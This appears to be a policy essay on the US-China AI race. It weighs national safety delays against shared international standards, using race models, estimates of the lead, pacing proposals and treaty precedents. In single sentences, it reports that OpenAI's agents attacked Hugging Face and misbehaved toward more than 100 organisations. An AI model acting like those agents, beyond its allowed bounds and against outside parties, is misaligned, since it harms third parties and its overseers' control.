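| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

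In the first row, a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Below that ratio both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if the other does; the paper calls this Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing easier.

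If one state is ahead, a fourth world appears, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In one example, the leader has a capability advantage of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 of speed that a state gains by racing. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the laggard treats the leader's pause as a chance to catch up. Assurance can't fix this, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

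The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because in the model two states that pause still finish the race, and one of them still wins, but safely. Their agreement is mathematically a very strict multinational floor. Modeling a permanent ban would require different payoffs, because nobody would collect the prize.

The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If the risk were 5%, *C* would have to exceed 2.9 instead of 1.6 for a mutual pause to be stable between equal states, with *W* and *σ* as in the first row. States also act on their perception of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Perceptions of the prize matter too. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which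 amounts to setting *W* to its maximum. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a single player leaves out elections and other domestic contests that can reward short-term decisions.

### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

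In each round, the players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and if the players were level, they split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

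At the highest risk level, two players who always chose the unsafe option in a nine-round race would expect about 7 units each, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose the safe one. Participants still often chose the unsafe option.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. People chose the unsafe option more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

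The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis done after those results. Most clearly, people copied their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, players who had just chosen the safe option had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to the unsafe one if their rival had just chosen it. This fits a stag hunt, in which how careful each side is depends on what it expects the other to do, although people may also have been retaliating.

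The experiment offers some support for the idea that players who fall behind cut corners, but not in every situation, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the estimate fell to 27% and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen the unsafe option, the relationship reversed, and being a step behind was associated with about 16% lower odds of an unsafe choice.

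The study is much weaker evidence about governments. Each participant made decisions alone, for small sums, while a government has to satisfy voters, ministries, companies and allies, and can negotiate with its rival before it acts. A reckless player risked only their own earnings, whereas the case for international rules rests largely on the harm one country could do to others. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the study can't show how people would have behaved with less at stake between them, or under a shared minimum standard. After each round, players could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, which is far more than the American and Chinese governments know about each other's laboratories.

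## How much a country loses by regulating alone

According to Premise 3, a country with a national safety rule still loses ground to other states by being careful. How much it loses depends on how far ahead it was, how long the rule delays it, and whether its rival slows down too.

Suppose American developers are 8 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Congress makes them wait 3 months before each of the next three generations of models. They lose 9 months in all. If the Chinese developers carry on as before, the American lead becomes

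8 − 9 = −1 month,

which means that China is now ahead. But if Chinese developers learn from American models, they may slow down when those models come late. If half the delay passes on to them, they lose 4.5 months, and the American lead becomes

8 − 9 + 4.5 = 3.5 months.

In general, if the old lead is *L* months, the delay is *d* months and a share *p* of the delay passes on to the follower, the new lead is

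*L* − *d* + *pd*.

In this example, the United States stays ahead if *p* is above one-ninth. If its lead were 4 months instead of 8, *p* would have to be above five-ninths.

The formula is crude because it assumes that the two countries otherwise advance at the same speed and that a three-month wait delays progress by exactly three months, although a company can usually do something useful while it waits. Still, it reduces much of the argument to three numbers, though the available estimates of them vary widely in quality.

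### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI's average of seven months is close to the eight months assumed here. In the summer of 2026 the gap looked smaller. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and claims that it performs about as well as the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems.

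Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so if Moonshot's claim were right, China would have been only about five weeks behind. But release dates can understate a lead. If METR's estimate for unreleased models is right, they understate it by about two months.

The two countries are much further apart in compute, the computing power of their AI chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China, and regards this multiyear lead as America's real advantage, more than its lead of a few months in research. In December 2025, Astral Codex Ten put the ratio at ten to one and equated it with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models.

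More chips let a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Some experiments depend on the results of others, however, so doubling the chips doesn't double the speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI systems are equally capable. (The square root of 3.5 is also about 1.9.)

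At that speed, an American lab would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month. In the example, where it is one month behind, it would catch up about five weeks after the waits ended.

But if the same figure were right, the American labs' lead would grow by almost 11 months a year, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of seven months since 2023. Parrack expects compute to count for more as AI systems do more of the research, so the past is not a fair test. Another possible explanation is that Chinese labs have been making up the difference by copying.

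### How a leader's delay slows the follower

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how far behind they are now. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The larger the derived part, the more an American slowdown would also slow China.

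An American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, because they derive some of their capability from American ones. One way they do this is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the American model comes out three months late, the Chinese developer gets those answers three months late too. Theft is delayed in the same way, because a spy can't steal a model's weights before the model exists. Chinese labs also copy American methods, and they would have fewer new ones to copy if American labs did less research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts this effect on China as one of the benefits of an American slowdown.

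Nobody in this debate offers a firm estimate of *p*. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the Chinese labs' efficiency. The newsletter essay *America First* considers whether an American slowdown alone, without a treaty, would slow the whole world. The essay acknowledges that this idea is speculative and that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use, which suggests that they could keep going without American models to learn from. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

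The effect on the lead also depends on what the rule delays. A three-month test before release keeps a model from Chinese labs as well as from customers, while the company's own researchers keep working. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, such a test could lengthen the lead in internal models. A limit on research slows the leader immediately, while Chinese labs can keep distilling the models already on sale and are slowed only when the next one comes late.

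Parrack argues that a slowdown would give American labs time to protect themselves from foreign spies, and cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that they aren't on track to do so and would probably need help. Without that protection, an American lead is worth little because China can quickly steal it. But once Chinese labs can't copy American work, a slowdown in America no longer slows China too.

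The United States could pause for 9 months and still be ahead, because Chinese labs would progress more slowly without American work to copy. Suppose that without copying, they would need a year to make the progress that now takes them 7 months. They would then gain 5.25 months during the pause instead of 9, and an American lead of 8 months would shrink to 2.75. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese labs had already copied what they need and could continue at full speed by themselves.

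### Export controls as a buffer

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In February 2025 Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, while export controls widen the lead without reducing that time. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of the lead on safety, though he added that the plan might be futile.

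Two years less six months leaves a comfortable 18. With the lead that Epoch AI estimates, the same six months would leave one.

If export controls cost China *c* extra months, the formula becomes

*L* + *c* − *d* + *pd*.

In the example where nothing passes on, the controls would have to delay China by one more month for the two countries to be level, or by five more months for the United States to keep a four-month lead.

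The United States' lead over China in computing power depends partly on how well it enforces its export controls on chips. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, the advantage would fall to about two to one. By comparison, safety laws that add 1 to 2% to training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times. According to the post, some people who oppose safety laws for fear of China, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have favoured loosening the export controls.

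Amodei told ChinaTalk that smugglers could probably get tens of thousands of chips into China, but not a million. He thought China's own chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to be between 2026 and 2030.

Efficiency is a more immediate problem for the controls. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 that Chinese models were no more compute-efficient than American ones. Nine months later, the analysts in Osmonbekov's article attributed part of China's progress to efficiency. If they are right, the buffer is smaller than one would estimate from chip counts alone.

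American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between trading the controls away in deals with China and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy in between. Amodei wants stricter enforcement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for this purpose.

### Proposals to slow down at home

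In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). "Pacing" has since become the usual word for slowing AI development without halting it. Parrack defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

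The AI Futures Project had earlier published a scenario in which international agreement came before serious domestic regulation. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that it may be better to start at home and extend the rules abroad later. They think the US government could require pacing immediately, with little preparation, and offer four ways to do it:

- The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies could go on serving customers.
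- The government could fix minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, so that they couldn't easily use it as cover for making models more capable.
- It could instead forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
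- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option if done well, but the hardest to do.

Amodei's legislative outline of November contains a milder version of the rule on new models. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The company could still sell the model during the wait.

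This rule is a real example of a national delay, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. His group's forecasting model predicts that the delay would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

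If Lifland is roughly right, the United States could wait on its own and still be ahead of China. A lead of 8 months would shrink to between 3 and 4.5 months if China didn't slow down at all.

A delay of this length may not be enough to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, used to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, and estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think even a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

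The table applies the formula to these delays, assuming a starting lead of 8 months and that each delay affects the whole American frontier.

| | Total delay | Lead if nothing passes on | Share that must pass on to stay level | Share that must pass on to keep a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait, on Lifland's higher figure | 5 months | 3 months | 0% | 20% |
| Three waits of 3 months | 9 months | −1 month | 11% | 56% |
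| Larsen and Dean's cap | 12 months | −4 months | 33% | 67% |
| The longer of Amodei's "year or two" | 24 months | −16 months | 67% | 83% |

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of its own. Lifland predicts that keeping this up would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, which he considers modest but worthwhile. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more critical. He had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After seeing the 14-day figure, he raised the slower speed in his comparison to 85 km/h.

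### Whether compute makes a slowdown affordable

In an October essay, Parrack assumes that a slowdown is good for safety and asks how it would affect American security. One argument is that a slower pace might lose little time overall. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If waiting 9 months prevented 2 months of such setbacks, the net delay would be 7 months, and an 8-month lead would survive even if none of the delay passed on to rivals. However, it is hard to know how many of OpenAI's problems a slower schedule would have prevented.

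Parrack's main argument is that an American lab with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart could match the Chinese lab's research using about 29% of its own chips. With 57%, it could devote twice as much compute to research as its rival and still have the rest for safety and security. On these figures, the leading country can devote much of its compute to safety while extending its lead.

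Parrack also argues that the United States could keep an advantage even if its research lead disappeared. With AI systems of equal quality, it could still run about nine times as many of them as China in its economy and armed forces. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1.

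A lead in compute may overstate a country's advantage, because making use of AI takes more than compute. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best at applications such as robots, drones and automated factories, where it can draw on its strength in manufacturing. A less capable model used in thousands of factories could be worth more than a better one used to answer questions.

One of three objections Parrack considers to the argument from compute is that China might pool its chips in a single project when rival American companies could not. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, any American company with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China. But the 3.5 to 1 advantage of individual American labs over Chinese ones would shrink, and so would the speed advantage Parrack derives from it.

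The most serious objection seems to be that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, since its compute advantage depends partly on them. If that advantage fell to two to one, American research would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research, even if a single lab on each side had all of its country's chips. This assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a relation that fits Parrack's figures. A government that slowed its own companies while selling advanced chips to China would be reducing its lead in two ways.

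The remaining objection is that the United States could misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. Kimi K3 shows how uncertain such judgements are. Lifland and colleagues want the US government to measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust its limits accordingly. This would help it assess American models and public Chinese ones, but not models that a Chinese lab has not released.

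### The case against going first

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei raised the argument that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed American companies, and called it "absolutely correct". He now proposes the kind of law that this argument was meant to prevent, though he still says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and he opposes a pause.

He changed his mind about the danger more clearly than about China. In a 2025 interview, he said that the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers hold back. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, he now answers the China objection by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable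 precautions. Even in that 2025 interview, he suggested that a country two years ahead could take six months for safety.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed to the September call within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier, and Parekh agrees with him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Donald Trump, who insisted that week that whoever wins AI wins.

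Critics like Leavy can cite the first row of the table as well as the last. Even the mild version of the plan gives up 3.5 to 5 months of a lead that may be only 7 or 8 months, and if the real lead is 4 months, it may eliminate the lead entirely.

They can also point to China, whose foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". For now, an American government that goes first can't count on China to follow out of goodwill. Scott Singer, in his exchange with Anton Leicht, thinks the ministry's response reflects current rivalry, including China's opposition to American attempts to contain its economy. He thinks China's position may change when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Others, including Salib in *How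 to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), would add trade threats.

It is also unclear whether Washington wants to go first. Leicht reports that Trump has shown no interest in doing so and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time. He adds that a voluntary slowdown would reduce risk very little if one major developer refused to join, and that some people think the president could use antitrust law against companies that coordinated. A law would solve both problems, but fear of China makes it harder to pass.

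Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the technology industry has encouraged fear of losing the AI race with China and used it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. The industry's interest in the argument doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask for numbers on how much a country would lose by slowing down.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If a few months' lead in frontier models has little effect on national power, then losing it matters little, and premise 3 is weaker than both Amodei and his critics assume. But if AI soon starts improving itself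 very quickly, those months could be decisive.

### When a national floor is affordable

A country can afford to regulate alone if the lead that remains is at least as large as the lead it needs. If it needs *m* months, the condition is

*L* + *c* − (1 − *p*)*d* ≥ *m*.

Disclosure and testing rules would use up little of a country's lead, because the delays are so short. According to Cain, the White House presented companies in August with a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to examine a model before release. Three such reviews would take about 3 months and leave 5 months of an 8-month lead, even if they delayed research as well as sales. The United States had a similar delay in June, when an export-control order took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, two American systems still ranked above it. This is weak evidence,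 because the order stopped customers from using the model but did not stop Anthropic's research.

The United States could probably also wait two or three months before using new models for research without losing its lead, provided that the lead is about 8 months and Washington enforces its chip controls. A delay of a year or two is risky because the outcome depends on *p*. It would be safe if Chinese labs depended on American models for most of their progress, or if compute gave American labs the speed that Parrack expects. Neither condition is certain enough to rely on without a way to measure the gap and change course.

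A national safety floor fails once the slowdown it requires lasts longer than the country's lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is far too short for that, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. Someone who expects alignment to take one more year can accept this reasoning and conclude that an agreement is probably unnecessary.

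The value of *m* depends on what the lead is for. If the United States wants to keep several months of its lead for extra safety work on the most dangerous systems, as Aschenbrenner proposed, it can't also use those months to test earlier ones. A law that delays every generation of models shortens the lead each time, and may use it up before a delay matters most.

All of this applies only to the country in the lead. China and Europe have no lead to give up, so a rule as strict as the American one would leave either of them further behind unless American labs also slowed down. A government that is behind has to accept the loss, limit itself to rules that cause very little delay, or persuade the leader to slow down too.

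## A minimum standard shared by several states

If the United States and China both wait three months before each new generation of models, an American lead of 8 months stays at 8 months. If only one country waits, the effect on the lead depends on *p*, the share of its delay that passes on to its rival, and nobody knows the value of *p*. Under a shared minimum standard, the countries agree to the same delay, which sets *p* at 1.

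To do that, it needs four things:

- The states need a common minimum that is precise enough to compare. If they promise only to test models "responsibly", one can test for a week while another tests for three months. The minimum also has to cover models that companies use in-house, or the race will simply continue there.
- Every serious competitor has to belong.
- Members need a way to check that the others enforce the rule at home.
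- Breaking the rule, or staying out, has to cost a state more than it gains.

The penalty is essential if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, a good check may be enough.

### When one competitor stays out

Suppose state A leads state B by two months and state C by four. A and B agree to wait three months before each new generation of models, and C doesn't join. If their delay doesn't slow C at all, the gaps change as follows.

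| | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| After one generation | 2 months | 1 month | −1 month |
| After two generations | 2 months | −2 months | −4 months |

State C, which has not joined the agreement, passes B after one generation and A after two. B therefore has a reason to leave the agreement before A does, and if it leaves, A is regulating alone. If C had joined, the gaps between the three states would have stayed the same.

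A and B may still be better off than with no agreement, because a disaster would hurt them too. The next table is based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, extended to three equally matched states, with a minimum safety level of 0.8 and with *μ* and enmity both at 1. No state knows its own capability or anyone else's.

| | A's chance of winning | C's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | C's expected payoff |
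|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Floor on A and B | 22% | 55% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Floor on all three | 33% | 33% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When the minimum standard covers only A and B, C chooses a safety level of 0.58 and wins more often than the other two combined. A's payoff still rises, as it did with two states. C gains the most, and does better outside the standard than under it. It will join only if the penalty for staying out is more than about 0.05, so the members need some way to impose one.

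A state that is far behind can stay out for longer without undermining the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That is long enough for eight three-month waits, so a minimum standard that covered only the United States and China could work for some time. It would soon become hard to maintain if either country were left out.

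### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a five-step plan to provide both the check and the penalty. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states rather than firms.

1. A group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin.
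2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, a developer needs a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. Large AI firms need a licence too, and so do data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation's auditors examine each state. They check that it has adopted the standards and that its regulators are able to enforce them.
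4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states.
5. Certified states can also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou skips its tests, sells nothing abroad and uses its best model only in-house. The European Union's AI Act can do little about it. But under this plan, China could lose its certificate for failing to stop the laboratory, and then no Chinese company could sell products made with Chinese AI in member states. Companies with no connection to the laboratory would therefore have a strong reason to press their government to enforce the rule.

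Certifying states rather than firms also helps protect trade secrets. Inspectors who examine a frontier developer may learn how to build its models. In this plan, American regulators inspect American firms, and the IAIO inspects only the regulators. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms.

Some secrets would still be at risk, because the people who write the standards need to know what is technically possible. If a company discovered how to train the same models with a tenth of the computing power, a licence threshold of 10²⁴ operations would be too high. The company and its government would be reluctant to explain why to an international committee.

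International penalties often fail because each state would rather let others impose them. Trager and colleagues would therefore allow the organisation to make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate. But states would find it harder to agree to such a strict arrangement, and the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

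Trager and colleagues think international trade law would permit the bans, since the main agreements let states restrict trade to protect life, health and essential security. Enforcing the import ban seems harder than justifying it legally, because a customs officer who inspects a car can't see which AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export ban looks easier to enforce, because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones.

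### Precedents in aviation and finance

The plan borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground airlines itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules, so airlines can lose access to the largest markets if their government neglects aviation safety.

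Air accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Trager and colleagues present this as a success for the ICAO system. Better aircraft must explain part of the fall, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. Its assessors check whether the laws exist and whether the controls work, and Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to do the same. They report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is fairly good evidence that the system changes laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering,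 which Trager and colleagues say is inherently hard to measure.

The histories of both organisations also offer some encouragement about how quickly states can set up such a body and how much it can grow. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that FATF began with the G7 group of rich democracies and now has 40 members.

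AI is a harder case than aviation. The great powers all want fewer plane crashes, and none gains a military advantage from unsafe airlines. Trager and colleagues concede that these powers' interests diverge more over AI, and that some may use inspections to learn about their rivals' best companies. A government might also accept losing its export markets if it expected to gain a decisive weapon.

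### Using trade to win China's agreement

A minimum standard that preserves each country's position appeals to the leading country but much less to the one behind it. In their October 2026 article, Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

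The threat works in the same way as the fine on a hasty company. Suppose accepting the deal costs China *V*, losing trade costs it *K*, and China thinks the United States will carry out its threat with probability *r*. China should accept when

*rK* > *V*.

The proposal therefore depends on how the Chinese government sees AI. If it expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world, *V* may be larger than any loss of trade. If it mainly wants AI for its factories and exports, *V* is smaller and trade is what it cares about. Rendall and colleagues' reading of Beijing's conduct suggests that the second is closer to the truth, at least for now.

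There are reasons to think *r* is low. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes President Trump's decision to sell China advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, despite alarm among hawks in Washington. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), an opinion piece, attributes the shift to fear of trade disruption. If that is right, China has already benefited from the same threat of trade disruption that Salib and Goldstein want to use against it.

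American companies would suffer as well. The law and policy site Lawfare reports that in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Restricting trade would cost less than ending it, but the Chinese government can see that it would still hurt American companies.

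A threat could also make the race more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity makes every team less careful, so a failed threat might make things worse. Offering a share of the benefits avoids that danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a guaranteed share can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race for powerful AI. China may be too strong a competitor for such an offer alone to persuade it, but the offer would reduce *V*, and a smaller threat might be enough.

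### The MIRI draft: a halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, possibly for decades. They believe that nobody knows how yet, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. The agreement sorts the training of new models by the number of computing operations it uses. The draft offers these thresholds as examples.

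| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit in the MIRI draft is the same as the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues give as an example. Their plan would allow licensed developers to train larger models. The MIRI draft would prohibit this for everyone, though people could keep using existing models.

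A limit on computing power is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

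States would also have to find and monitor the world's AI chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). If a state refused to join, members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If someone was still working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then take stronger measures to disrupt the work.

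This agreement would partly address China's objection to coming second. China would still have weaker models than the United States, but the United States could not turn its lead into superintelligence. But both countries would have to give up far more than under a three-month testing rule. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. They also warn that the agreement will work less well the longer states wait, as chips spread and AI improves. They include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

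Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap of this kind may also keep several competitors close together, all near a breakthrough and tempted to cheat. Without the cap, one of them might pull so far ahead that the others would have little reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect countries to agree on limits most easily before any of them has a large lead to give up.

### Military programmes

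A trade ban makes companies careful because they need customers, but military laboratories don't need any. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence AI out of their plan, partly because they expect arms control to be slow and difficult. National rules often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers.

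Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include Trager, consider this gap serious. They think tying market access to safety standards is promising for civilian AI but would not stop a military race. They see little hope of closing the gap by treaty, because they find no clear historical case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Their appendix lists about 40 arms-control treaties and declarations since 1868. The table includes seven of these that bound major powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the Outer Space, Biological Weapons, Anti-Ballistic Missile and START treaties, but not the other three.

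| Treaty | What it restricted | Why it may not be a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and number of battleships | Navies could build cruisers and submarines instead |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Weapons in orbit had little military use, and states could still develop them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Nuclear weapons were a better deterrent |
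| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The defences did not work well enough to matter |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft could reach the same targets |
| START I, 1991 | Number of deployed nuclear warheads | Each side kept more than enough to deter the other |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making and storing chemical weapons | The major powers had nuclear and conventional alternatives |

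The Biological Weapons Convention fits this claim best. British officials thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The treaty included no verification system, because the signatories didn't believe verification was possible and didn't think violations would threaten their security. The Soviet Union then violated the treaty on a large scale.

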